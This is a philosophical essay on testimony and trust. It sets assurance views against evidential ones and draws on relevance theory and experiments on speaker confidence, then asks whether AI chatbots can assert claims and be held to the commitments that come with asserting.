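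Schmitt reconstructs Moran's reply in two stages. The speaker's assurance makes the utterance a reason to believe, and background conditions, including the speaker's sincerity and responsibility in forming the belief, determine whether that reason is good. This avoids the absurd result that anyone can make a claim credible by vouching for it, but it weakens the comparison with promising. A careless promise still binds the person who made it, whereas a careless assurance gives the hearer only a bad reason. A firmly worded promise binds no more than a tepid one, but Schmitt notes that a firmer assurance gives a better reason to believe, other things being equal. The same would be true if an assurance were a sign of the speaker's confidence.

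Jennifer Lackey argues that the relationship between speaker and hearer cannot justify belief. The dispute with her now centres on a dilemma, which *The epistemology of testimonial trust* states by distinguishing a strong from a weak assurance view. On the strong view, the clerk's assurance gives the traveller a reason to believe even if the clerk is unreliable, so two people who are bad at finding out the truth could create a reason to believe just by trusting each other. On the weak view, the assurance gives the traveller a reason only if the clerk is reliable. But then the clerk's reliability seems to be reason enough, and the assurance adds nothing.

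Hinchman's later work offers the most promising answer, which is that assurance can contribute something even when the speaker is reliable. Nickel illustrates this with an example adapted from Krista Lawlor. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and a device that reads brain waves tells him that his reliable friend Serena believes they are. He may still not be entitled to conclude that they are safe for him, perhaps because he has just had food poisoning and needs a stricter standard than Serena applies to her own lunch. If Serena knows this and tells him that the leftovers are safe, she takes responsibility for meeting his standard. Similarly, a clerk who knows that the traveller is about to spend money based on the answer should be surer than one who is chatting to a colleague.

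This shows that being told something can leave a hearer better off than knowing what the speaker believes, but a defender of the evidential view can accept that. If Serena adjusts what she says to Henrik's needs, that adjustment makes her statement better evidence for him than her private opinion. If she gave the same assurance to everyone without thinking about their needs, Henrik would gain nothing from it.

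*Testimony and nonevidential reasons for belief* gives a different reply to Lackey. It claims that her arguments succeed only on a "purist" theory of justification, roughly one on which only considerations bearing on truth affect whether a belief is justified. Pragmatic encroachment already departs from purism, because it makes justification depend partly on the stakes. If purism is false, the traveller's relationship with the clerk might help to justify her belief without making it more likely to be true. But she would still need to know how likely the airline is to pay her, and the dilemma is just as serious for anyone with that question.

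### The eavesdropper

In Lackey's best-known case against the assurance view, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern, while Earl eavesdrops unnoticed. What Ben says is true, and he has excellent grounds for it. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben's reliability and are equally good at judging what they hear. Ben assured only Kate, so the assurance view seems to give her a reason to believe him that Earl lacks, yet it is hard to see why her belief should be better justified than Earl's.

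Angus Ross and Hinchman answer that the two differ. Kate can resent Ben if he proves untrustworthy, and Ben can feel slighted if she doesn't believe him. Lackey thinks the same is true of Earl, but Schmitt thinks Kate's complaint is special because Ben made her an offer and she accepted it. Schmitt still agrees with Lackey that the difference has no bearing on whether the boss is having an affair.

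Moran's own, subtler answer is that Earl gets a reason to believe only because Ben was telling somebody. If Earl had heard a voice through the wall say, "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain," he would need to know whether someone was reporting the weather or practising vowels before he could ask whether the speaker was reliable. On this view, Earl's reason depends on the one Ben gave Kate. This is the best reply available, because it explains how Earl can learn something without being given any assurance himself. Schmitt objects that it doesn't show that the reason is anything other than evidence, since Earl would also need to know what Ben was doing to treat his words as evidence. Schmitt adds that someone who overhears an answer, and later learns it was part of an oral exam, doesn't have to conclude that it was no reason to believe anything.

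At the airline desk, the man behind the traveller in the queue may have the same question and hear the same "yes". If their tickets are alike, he has as much reason as she does to believe it. He may have less reason if his ticket is different or he missed what she told the clerk about hers, but that is because the clerk fitted the answer to her case. She may also have a stronger claim than he does for redress against the clerk or the airline.

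### The honest clerk who is wrong

Suppose the clerk has just come from an airline that does pay after travel, and has never read the new employer's rules. The clerk is sincere and willingly takes responsibility, but is mistaken. As Nickel says, a verbal guarantee does not by itself improve the hearer's position, because the speaker may be lying, careless or incompetent.

Moran can say that this clerk was irresponsible and so gave the traveller a reason, but a bad one. That reply doesn't cover a conscientious clerk who studied a manual in which the rule was misprinted. The best reply in that case is that a good reason can still mislead. A reliable thermometer is occasionally wrong, and someone who believes it when it is wrong has made no mistake in reasoning. This is fair, but it makes the value of an assurance depend on how often conscientious speakers are right, as it does on the evidential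 view.

Penalties would not protect the traveller from either clerk, because a clerk who is 99 per cent sure will answer under almost any penalty. The evidential view at least identifies what she needs to know, which is how often answers given with this much confidence are right. If she knows only that the clerk is sincere and accepts responsibility, she can't tell the clerk who knows the rules from the one who has never read them.

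### Passing a challenge back to the speaker

When the traveller's brother questions what she has told him, she is free to refer him to the clerk, which further supports the assurance view. In Nickel's example, Frost tells someone that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If Macy asks that person to prove it, they can answer, "Frost told me," and leave Frost to justify the claim. Philosophers call this epistemic buck-passing.

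Benjamin McMyler argues that only the assurance view explains it. If Frost's words were simply evidence, the hearer would be responsible for having weighed them and ought to defend the resulting belief alone. On McMyler's account, Frost has made a commitment to the person addressed to meet certain challenges to that belief. Lawlor, by contrast, thinks eavesdroppers may pass challenges back too. Nickel mentions an experiment by John Turri which suggests that people don't ordinarily grant eavesdroppers this right. Nickel thinks privacy may explain the finding, since it is intrusive to demand reasons from someone who wasn't talking to you, however good the evidence you overheard.

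McMyler's account has difficulty with insincere speakers. *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, a review of McMyler's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that a liar on this account only purports to take responsibility, so the hearer isn't entitled to pass challenges back to the liar. Yet someone who has been lied to seems to have every right to do so. Marsili's definition of assertion avoids this difficulty because a liar who asserts something is as committed to it as a sincere speaker.

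A defender of the evidential view can explain much of the practice without a special kind of reason. It makes sense for the traveller to send her brother to the clerk, who has the rules on the screen and can answer questions that she can't. Clerks are also more careful when they might be questioned, as Faulkner and Goldberg describe. The brother could similarly consult a thermometer's instructions if he doubted a reading, but he couldn't blame the thermometer for having no answer. On this point, the assurance view describes human conversation better. The traveller is entitled to an explanation from the clerk, and to complain if none comes, but she can have both entitlements even if the clerk's answer is false.

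Being able to refer others to the clerk doesn't seem to give the traveller the clerk's own grounds. On the inheritance view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, it would, because the evidence that justifies the speaker's belief comes to justify the hearer's as well. But suppose two detectives each tell you that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. Unknown to you, one has excellent evidence that only Steph did it, and the other has excellent evidence that only Seth did. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief. If you had inherited both bodies of evidence, they would conflict, and together they wouldn't support that belief. So the traveller is better off hearing the clerk's reasons than just knowing that the clerk has some.

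### Whether trust needs independent support

Reductionists, who trace their position to David Hume, and non-reductionists, who follow Reid, disagree about whether the traveller needs any of this before she believes the clerk. Global reductionists say she needs reasons to think that people in general tell the truth, but she could hardly collect these without relying on testimony. She may need Bill to confirm what Alice says, and Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable. Local reductionists say she needs only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable about this subject on this occasion. An adult can meet this requirement more easily, but a three-year-old has no such reasons about a parent and still seems to learn from what the parent says.

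The evidential route suits local reductionists, because a penalty for error is a specific reason to think that this clerk takes care. But reductionists also require that the traveller's reasons not ultimately rest on testimony. She has probably never seen an airline discipline anyone, and believes that employers punish careless staff largely because other people have told her so. A strict reductionist would have to trace that belief back to something she has observed, such as how people around her have reacted to mistakes.

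Non-reductionists can cite the social penalties for error as one reason why people who exercise their presumptive right to believe others usually end up with true beliefs. They don't have to require the listener to know about these penalties, though some do require her to be alert to signs of falsehood. Critics of the presumption describe someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt it, but believing it seems irrational. One explanation is that the reader doesn't know what aliens use such notebooks for, or whether any of them would object to a false entry.

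Most defenders of the assurance view side with Reid's followers. In *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, Baker and Clark (2020) characterise anti-reductionism by two ideas: that testimony provides a unique kind of knowledge, and that this knowledge is a social achievement. The assurance view makes both ideas more specific. Hinchman presents it as a new form of anti-reductionism, on which the traveller needs no general theory of when clerks are reliable. But defenders of the assurance view need not be anti-reductionists. Nickel observes that accounts of assurance are usually paired with accounts of trust, some of which require the hearer to have good reason to set aside doubts about the speaker's motives and competence.

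Young children are a problem for the assurance view as well. On Hinchman's definition, the hearer has to recognise that the speaker intends to give a reason, and to give it by having that intention recognised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children can't follow intentions this complex until they are about five or six. Schmitt concludes that the assurance view can't be the whole account of how people learn from others, and proposes that a hearer can get a reason to believe something simply by believing it because a speaker asserted it. For Schmitt too, assertion matters because it regularly goes with good reasons, which people generally have for what they assert but often lack for what they merely say.

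Lackey's own position sets a condition for each person. The traveller needs enough independent reason to make it not irrational to rely on the clerk, which is less than a reductionist would demand, and the clerk must actually be reliable. The traveller easily meets her condition, because the clerk works for the company that sets the rule, can look it up, and probably hears the question every week. But she can't make the clerk reliable. If the clerk has never read the rules, the traveller's belief is unjustified on Lackey's view, even though it was sensible to ask.

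## Judging a message and its source: the relevance-theoretic account

Before the traveller can decide whether to believe the clerk, she has to work out what the clerk means. Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson first published in 1986, explains how people do this. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) explains how they then decide whether to believe what they have understood. Both theories describe what hearers do, whereas philosophers of testimony mostly study what hearers are entitled to do. The traveller can use the two theories to notice why an answer seems believable to her.

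### How hearers work out what a speaker means

For Sperber and Wilson, information is relevant to someone if it improves their beliefs enough to justify the effort of taking it in. They call these improvements cognitive effects. Suppose the clerk says, "You have 90 days from the flight." The traveller flies on 3 March, so she can conclude that her deadline is 1 June, which she could not have worked out from the date or the clerk's statement alone. She may also become surer of something she half believed, such as that airlines are lenient about funerals. Or she may give up a belief that conflicts with what she has heard, such as that passengers must claim every reduction before they travel.

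Other things being equal, the more effort a message takes to process, the less relevant it is. If the clerk handed her the whole fare manual, she would eventually find the same rule, but the manual would be less relevant to her than the one sentence.

A speaker asks for the hearer's attention, and so implies that the hearer will get something in return. Sperber and Wilson call this the presumption of optimal relevance, which is that an utterance is worth the hearer's effort and is as relevant as the speaker is able and willing to make it. The hearer considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that would be relevant enough. She doesn't have to believe the presumption to do this. A bored clerk may neither know nor care what would help her, but she will still look for a meaning that the clerk could have expected her to find useful.

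Sperber and colleagues give the example of Barbara, who has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner. Andy, who takes Joan for a badly paid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. This would be worth hearing if it were true, and he can understand it without believing it. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that hearers should interpret speakers so as to agree with them as far as possible. If Andy did that, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money rather than none, which he already believes and which would be pointless to say.

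So hearers interpret an utterance as if they were going to accept it. Sperber and colleagues call this a stance of trust, but they think it is tentative and disappears if the hearer finds a reason for doubt.

### Understanding without believing

On Sperber and Wilson's analysis, a speaker intends to inform the hearer of something and intends the hearer to recognise that intention. The hearer understands once she recognises it, even if she isn't persuaded. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu discuss someone whose partner remarks, on an evening out, that it is late for the babysitter. It is obvious what the partner wants them both to think, but less obvious whether they are really keeping the babysitter too long or the partner is bored and would like to go home.

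Paul Grice, whose work Sperber and Wilson built on, thought the speaker must also intend the hearer's recognition of her intention to be part of the hearer's reason for believing the claim. Defenders of the assurance view say something similar about telling. Sperber and Wilson leave this further intention out of their definition, because a speaker who sets out an argument wants the hearer to be persuaded by the premises. On their theory, a person can communicate without asking anyone to take their word for anything, although someone who flatly asserts a claim usually does ask for that.

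Some psychologists doubt that people can understand a claim without at first believing it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. They distracted people during some of the signals, and people distracted during a FALSE signal later tended to remember the sentence as true, as if they had believed it on reading it and needed a further step to reject it. But nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so they had little reason to bother with the correction. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with sentences that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the effect disappeared.

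Sperber and colleagues conclude that hearers are always slightly on their guard, much as people are when they walk through a crowd. A pedestrian trusts strangers not to bump into her, yet without thinking about it she also watches where they are going, and she watches more closely if one of them is staggering. "Epistemic vigilance" refers to the mental processes by which hearers judge whether a source and its message deserve belief.

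### Checking the source and checking the message

A good source must be competent, meaning it has the right information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information with this hearer. Both can change with the topic and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues mention a friend who is reliable about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each person looked. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings given without a time limit. This shows that such impressions form quickly, but not that they are accurate.

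Children start checking sources early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before and those they have heard are kind. By age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

Checking a message means comparing it with what one already believes. Nobody can compare it with everything they know, so Sperber and colleagues suggest that hearers use the beliefs they called to mind to understand it. If the message conflicts with one of these beliefs, the result depends on how far they trust the source and how firmly they hold the belief. You would dismiss a drunk who reported a white elephant round the corner, but you would accept Gil's word that he is 29, even if he looked younger. If you are fairly sure that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, says that he is only 22, you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, because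 hardly anyone qualifies so young. You will probably have to think about which to do.

This check takes little effort, but it is only as good as the beliefs it draws on. The traveller knows that airlines set deadlines and require forms. "Yes, you can claim within 90 days" and "No, you have to claim before you fly" both fit what she knows. If a wrong answer would have sounded as natural to her as a right one, the absence of anything odd has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the answer is right.

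A speaker who expects resistance can supply some of the missing beliefs. When Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, Barbara, who thinks he does, replies that Steve has been going to New York a lot. Andy might not have taken her word about a girlfriend, but he will probably take it about the trips, and can then draw the conclusion himself. Hugo Mercier and Sperber think that human reasoning evolved mainly to help speakers persuade wary hearers and to help hearers judge the arguments. The clerk could explain that the airline accepts late claims because relatives rarely have a death certificate before they travel. The traveller can judge whether that is a sensible reason for such a rule, but she still has to take the clerk's word that it is this airline's reason.

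### Strength and expressions of confidence

Relevance theorists discuss expressions such as "I'm sure" and "I think" in terms of strength, which is roughly how confidently someone holds an assumption. The traveller will normally be more confident that she can claim later if the clerk says "I'm sure" than if the clerk says "I think so".

Kira Boulat and Didier Maillat argue that strength is a marker of commitment. In an example from Pozzi and Mazzarella's *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), "The key must be in the closet" signals more commitment than "The key might be in the closet." Boulat and Maillat varied the strength of what participants read and then tested their recall of it, according to *Relevance in mind* (Wharton, Maillat and colleagues, 2024), the collection that contains the experiments. Greater strength correlated with more accurate recall. This suggests that readers register how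 committed a speaker is and that it affects what they remember. It is only indirect evidence about belief, since people can remember a strong claim well and still think it false.

### What confident speakers lose when they are wrong

If "I'm sure" makes people more likely to accept a claim, every speaker has a motive to say it. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue that the phrase remains useful to hearers because speakers who misuse it lose trust. In three experiments, they gave participants the same advice from two people, one confident and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more than the confident one.

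They also had some participants choose between a confident and an unconfident adviser, and others between a more and a less competent one. When the advice turned out to be wrong, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one, so being wrong can't explain the whole loss. People seem to resent a mistake more when they accepted it because the speaker sounded sure.

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) repeated the basic comparison in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*. In one of their stories, the participant supervises a team of designers and arrives to give an important presentation, but the projector is missing. Peter writes that he is sure Louis took it to the central office. Adam writes that he thinks so but isn't sure. It turns out that someone had mislaid it. The participant then chooses which of the two to punish with a demeaning project and which to ask for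 advice about kindergartens, a measure of trust on a different subject. Of 37 participants, 27 (73 per cent) punished the confident speaker and 31 (84 per cent) trusted the unconfident one.

Participants had to choose one colleague, so these figures show which one they trusted less, but not how much less. Someone who trusted both almost equally would count the same as someone who didn't trust Peter at all. The stories were also imaginary, and a real supervisor might care more about who usually gets the projector working.

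Hearers also consider the evidence behind a speaker's confidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella imagine one witness to a car accident who confidently names the wrong passenger because the real one has an identical twin, and another who names the right passenger, although camera footage shows that the witness could not have seen the passenger's face from where they stood. In their experiments, as these cases suggest, confident speakers who were wrong recovered trust if they had strong evidence, and confident speakers who were right lost trust if their evidence was weak. A clerk misled by a misprinted manual could therefore expect some sympathy, provided the traveller found out about the manual.

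### Hinting, presupposing and denying

Mazzarella and colleagues used the same stories to test whether speakers face milder consequences for implying something false than for saying it. In the projector story, Adam now says outright that Louis removed the projector, and Joe says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office the day before. Of 41 participants who agreed that the speaker who implied the false claim had meant to convey it, 30 (73 per cent) preferred to trust that speaker afterwards. In a second group of 50, 35 did. Participants showed no reliable preference about which speaker to punish, and the second group split 25 to 25.

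These figures exclude 130 of the 210 participants who read a hint in the first experiment. Those participants either denied that the speaker had meant the false claim or weren't sure, and Mazzarella and colleagues left them out so that the result would not come from people who had missed the hint. With everyone included, the advantage of hinting was larger, and speakers who hinted also escaped punishment more often. In everyday life, hints probably protect speakers partly because people miss them or aren't sure they have read them correctly.

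Presupposing a false claim gave speakers no such protection. "It was Louis who removed the projector" takes for granted that somebody removed it. When 151 people compared speakers who presupposed a claim with speakers who stated it, they split almost evenly over which to trust and which to punish. If customers judge chatbots as these participants judged colleagues, they would blame Air Canada's chatbot for what it presupposed about late applications as much as if it had stated it outright.

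Hall and Mazzarella (2023) describe two explanations for the difference between saying and implying. Some theorists think hearers share responsibility for an implicature because they have to work it out. Others think a speaker can be just as committed to an implicature, but hearers find the commitment harder to track. Three studies of promises in *Commitment and communication* support a more sceptical view of the distinction. People held speakers to what they had meant as well as to what they had said, and the commitment depended heavily on how much both parties knew the promise mattered to the hearer. So a clerk who hints that late claims are fine, knowing that the traveller is about to pay because of the hint, may be blamed more than Joe.

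The clerk could also deny having meant that. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues tested how people react to denials in two experiments included in Wharton and colleagues' collection. How responsible people held a speaker for the hearer's interpretation depended on whether the speaker had something to gain by misleading the hearer, and denying the meaning made no difference. But when people learned that the supposed meaning was false, they were more willing than the researchers expected to change their minds about what the speaker had meant, whether or not the speaker had a motive to deceive. If the clerk says "I never told you that", the traveller may therefore wonder whether she misunderstood but still blame the clerk.

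### Whether hearers keep speakers honest

Hearers generally want the truth, while speakers want to produce some effect on them, and a falsehood sometimes does this better. If hearers believed everything, speakers could gain by deceiving them so often that listening would stop being worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues infer that people must be able to adjust their trust well enough to make communication worthwhile. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a later reply to a critic, Sperber (2013) makes the stronger claim that this vigilance is largely what makes speakers honest.

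Michaelian criticizes this account in *The evolution of testimony*. He thinks speakers deserve most of the credit for the reliability of testimony. In experiments on detecting lies, people are right about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They also look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, five found liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found they do so less, and 35 found no relationship.

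Even the extra 4 per cent may not reflect any general skill. Michaelian adopts Timothy Levine's explanation, which compares lie detection to a test of 100 true-or-false questions. If everybody knows the answers to ten easy questions and guesses at the other 90, the average score will be 55. Similarly, a few liars may be so obvious that anyone would catch them, while the rest are practically undetectable.

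Michaelian argues that if hearers are this bad at spotting lies, and communication survives anyway, lying must be rare. Liars risk their reputation if the truth comes out. Most feel uncomfortable about lying, and they have to work harder to keep the story consistent, suppress the truth and watch the hearer's reactions. Since most statements are honest, hearers do well to believe them by default and be suspicious only of speakers who behave strangely.

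The evidence about lie detection is strong but mainly concerns how well people read a speaker's manner. Sperber and colleagues had already accepted that people do this badly. They were more interested in whether hearers take account of the topic and the speaker's interests. Michaelian answers that their studies of children don't show that hearers can do this unaided, because the experimenters told the children which informant was unreliable or let them watch that informant make mistakes. The criticism is fair, but people outside laboratories often know such things too. The traveller, for example, may learn from a sign that the clerk earns commission.

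The disagreement is also partly about what to call vigilance. Michaelian agrees that people often discover a falsehood afterwards and punish the speaker, and that this deters lying. He calls this ordinary sensitivity to evidence, because he reserves "vigilance" for detecting a lie as someone tells it. The participants who stopped trusting Peter were reacting to a falsehood they discovered afterwards. If reactions like theirs count as vigilance, Sperber's claim that hearers keep speakers honest becomes much easier to defend.

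Neither explanation of honesty helps much with the honest clerk who has the rule wrong. Michaelian argues only about honesty, but suspects that checks on competence also contribute little, because most people are generally competent.

### When the answer comes from an assistant

According to relevance theory, understanding an utterance means recognising what its speaker intends to convey, and a language model may have no such intentions. In *How do we understand machines that talk to us?*, a plan for a research project at the University of Oslo, Falkum asks how people can nevertheless hold what look like conversations with these systems. Users may attribute intentions to the system anyway. Users of ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, felt that it understood them. Alternatively, people may be able to interpret words without working out anybody's intentions, as some opponents of relevance theory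 hold. Falkum's project brings together linguists from both sides of that debate.

Whichever is right, the traveller will probably read a chatbot's answer as though somebody had meant it for her, and this can mislead her. Suppose she types that she is flying tomorrow with a particular airline, and a general-purpose assistant replies, "Customers can claim bereavement fares within 90 days." She will take this to be about her airline and about claims made after travel, because otherwise it would be of little use to her. That inference is fairly safe with a clerk, who would normally tell her if the answer concerned another airline. But the model may have composed the sentence from another airline's page. In that case, she would have added the false part herself by presuming that the reply was relevant.

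Her checks on the message may not catch the mistake. A model that has learned from many airlines' rules can easily produce a wrong answer that looks like the typical airline rule she expects. Checking the source is hard too. She can't tell from a good answer about visas whether the assistant knows this airline's fares, and asking whether it is benevolent may make sense only for the company behind it.

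Confident wording can still affect her. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* reports an experiment with pairs of people in which confidence was similarly persuasive whether the partners talked face to face or through a computer, which suggests that hearers pick it up mainly from the words. Partners with strong evidence were the first to suggest an answer almost three times as often as partners with weak evidence, and going first was persuasive whether their evidence was strong or weak. Between people, a prompt answer is therefore a reasonable sign of knowledge. But an assistant's speed depends largely on its software and on how much searching or reasoning it does, so an instant "yes" may mean only that it didn't look anything up.

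The larger difference is what happens after a mistake. A clerk who says "I'm sure" and is wrong may notice that colleagues have started asking someone else. If the traveller stops trusting an assistant, that doesn't itself change how confidently the same model answers the next customer. The provider may lose her business, and its developers may later train a model to hedge more. Training that penalises confident errors could give a model something like the clerk's threshold for speaking. But the traveller can't tell from "I'm sure" whether the developers trained the model that way, or whether the training worked for questions like hers.

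*Own and others' confidence in social information use* recommends similar caution about people. Trusting confident sources may be justified when they share the hearer's goals, as fellow members of a hiring committee do, but it also lets people mislead the hearer by merely projecting confidence.

So neither Sperber's explanation of why testimony is reliable nor Michaelian's applies directly to an assistant. Wary hearers make speakers careful only if the speakers, or the people who train them, learn how the hearers react. People find lying effortful and uncomfortable, but that doesn't prevent a model from producing a mistaken sentence the same way it produces a correct one. Michaelian allows that a strong tendency to believe others may have suited small groups, where lies soon came out, better than it suits people who deal with many strangers only once each. The traveller has even less reason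 to believe an assistant that readily before she knows how often it is right.

### Testing whether people judge AI sources differently

Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, designed an experiment on this at Oslo. In a baseline study, 100 people judged short general-knowledge statements true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used the results to choose 28 statements that were neither too easy nor too hard. The main experiment is designed for 180 people, who first do the same task. They then see each statement again with two conflicting responses, one labelled as coming from generative AI and the other from a human, and choose which they agree with. One group reads that the AI is more accurate, another that the human is, and a third reads nothing about accuracy.

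If people care only about accuracy, an AI described as more accurate should persuade them about as often as a human described in the same way. A difference between the two would mean that the label itself matters, either because people distrust algorithms or defer to them. Yuan and colleagues also predict that people will change their answers more readily when they were unsure at first.

The design is better suited to studying sources than commitment. Each statement is either true or false and the two responses conflict, so one of them always supports the participant's first answer. The traveller, by contrast, may have no opinion and only one reply. The experiment also doesn't test how people treat a source that confidently misleads them. Falkum proposed testing commitment more directly by adapting the experiments on saying, presupposing and implying to see whether people treat an AI system's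 utterances as committing it as much as a person's utterances commit the person.

### Costs and obligations

Mazzarella and colleagues measure commitment by what a speaker loses when a claim proves false. Marsili defines it by what others may fairly do, such as criticise the speaker or ask for a defence of the claim. Either can occur without the other. A clerk whose mistake nobody discovers loses nothing but is still accountable for it. A check-in agent whom passengers blame for a snowstorm loses some goodwill without having asserted anything.

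The experiments also leave out half of Marsili's definition. Giving Peter the dull project comes close to holding him accountable. But participants didn't say whether they would expect Peter to give reasons for his claim or take it back, so the results show little about discursive responsibility.

Still, people's reactions seem to follow the norms fairly closely. Pozzi and Mazzarella connect their findings with Katherine Hawley's view that trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments, partly by not taking on commitments they can't be expected to meet. Someone who confidently makes a lucky guess has broken no commitment to the truth, since the claim is true, but should not have made it so firmly. Participants trusted such speakers less, which a rule of punishing people for errors would not explain.

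With an assistant, the difference between losing people's trust and breaking an obligation becomes important. Suppose Falkum's test showed that people abandon a chatbot after a confident mistake as readily as they abandon a colleague. By the experimenters' measure, people would be treating the chatbot as committed to what it said. But the traveller would also get rid of an alarm clock that failed to wake her, although nobody thinks the clock had made a commitment to wake her.

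## Establishing whether the AI system itself is committed

Unlike an alarm clock, an assistant can usually give a reason for its "yes", and it will usually withdraw that answer if the traveller pastes in a page that contradicts it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think this behaviour makes it a serious question whether assistants assert things, but doesn't settle it. If assistants do assert things, they might also take on the commitments that a clerk does.

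### The case for machine assertion

Part of the case rests on what assistants are for. The function of a model with only pre-training is to produce probable text. Further training that rewards correct answers can give it the function of producing true and informative ones. Companies keep offering assistants and people keep using them largely because the answers are informative often enough. Many accounts of assertion require a speaker to aim at truth or to present something as true, and the assistant's "yes" seems to meet that requirement.

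Assistants also use language in different ways. The same model can ask the traveller a question, warn her about a deadline, quote the airline's page or write a story in which an airline refunds everybody. People call a false sentence in an answer a hallucination and complain about it, but they don't mind one in the story. The complaint makes sense only if the answer presented the sentence as fact.

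AI assistants respond to challenges roughly as people expect someone who has asserted something to respond. Unlike thermometers and recorded messages, they explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting what they have just said, and take back claims that turn out to lack support, though they do all this imperfectly.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argue from the hearer's side. When an airport employee makes an announcement over a loudspeaker, that is an assertion. Passengers seem to learn the same thing in the same way when a computer makes the announcement, so why shouldn't that be an assertion too? Almotahari takes this question seriously in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025). To answer Freiman and Miller, a critic has to show that passengers learn from the computer in a different way, because replying that assertion by definition requires a mind settles only how the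 word is used.

### Understanding, belief and other minds

Nobody can assert what they don't understand, and critics doubt that a program trained on text understands any of it. Williams and Bayne answer that understanding comes in degrees. A person blind from birth can partly grasp what "red" means. Words such as "refund" and "deadline" depend much less on the senses, and a reader could learn most of what they mean from how people reason with them. Researchers have also found that the internal states of models trained only on text mirror some structures in the world, and most leading systems now process images and sound. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so further experiments may not end it.

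A speaker also has to mean something by the words. If ants happened to trace "Yes, you can claim" in the sand, they would not have told the traveller anything. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), among others, raise this objection against ChatGPT. Bernard Williams made a related point about machines in 1973, when he tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes.

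Williams and Bayne cite experiments suggesting that models have something like beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false, so the patterns helped produce the output. Todd and colleagues found internal states that represent a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and could start or stop the task by altering them. This is weaker evidence for intention than the first finding is for belief, because a state that makes a model produce opposites is still far from an intention to inform this traveller about her fare.

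On Grice's account, a speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise what the speaker is trying to get across. Bonard's *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* adapts one of Grice's examples. Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, and the detective concludes that Merel did it. Ludo has misled the detective without communicating with him. But if the detective asks who did it, and Ludo looks him in the eye and theatrically throws down the handkerchief, Ludo has communicated an accusation. In the second case, Ludo wants the detective to see what he is doing, which seems to require some grasp of the detective's mind.

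Bonard notes that anyone could tell ELIZA lacked this ability by reading its 200 lines of code, which picked out keywords and turned users' sentences back into questions. Nobody can read a modern model that way, so Bonard proposes identifying the mental abilities that human communication needs, finding the experiments that reveal them in people, and adapting those experiments for machines. Human-like results would be evidence that a system can communicate.

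The first tests suggested that models were good at reasoning about what other people believe, but the ability proved brittle in more detailed ones. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. Williams and Bayne also doubt that a speaker needs such sophisticated reasoning about other minds. Children under three arguably can't form intentions about other people's intentions, and adults often get by in conversation with cruder cues. The objection would therefore rule out much ordinary human talk too, so it can't count heavily against assistants.

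### Sanctions and the thermometer with a button

On one common view, nobody can assert anything unless the rules of assertion are in force, just as nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, use this idea to argue that current models can't assert anything. They set two requirements for being able to assert:

- The entity's outputs must have descriptive functions, such as the function of being true or informative.
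- The agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

A model that developers have only pre-trained fails to meet the first requirement, because its outputs have only the function of being probable. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model may meet it once developers have trained it to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support. The requirement about sanctions comes from their view of assertion as a social practice with norms, and it has three conditions of its own:

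1. Those who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often an assistant is right. That record may also affect how some assistants behave, because developers use people's ratings to adjust the model. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that no current model can lose anything by being wrong.

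Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Although people track its accuracy and it responds, it would be odd to say that the thermometer asserts that the temperature is 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. They conclude that a speaker must have interests that a loss of credibility can damage. They don't define interests, but suggest that to have any, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current models meet either condition.

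Models have become far more capable since the paper was finished in 2024, but greater ability doesn't show that a model has anything at stake.

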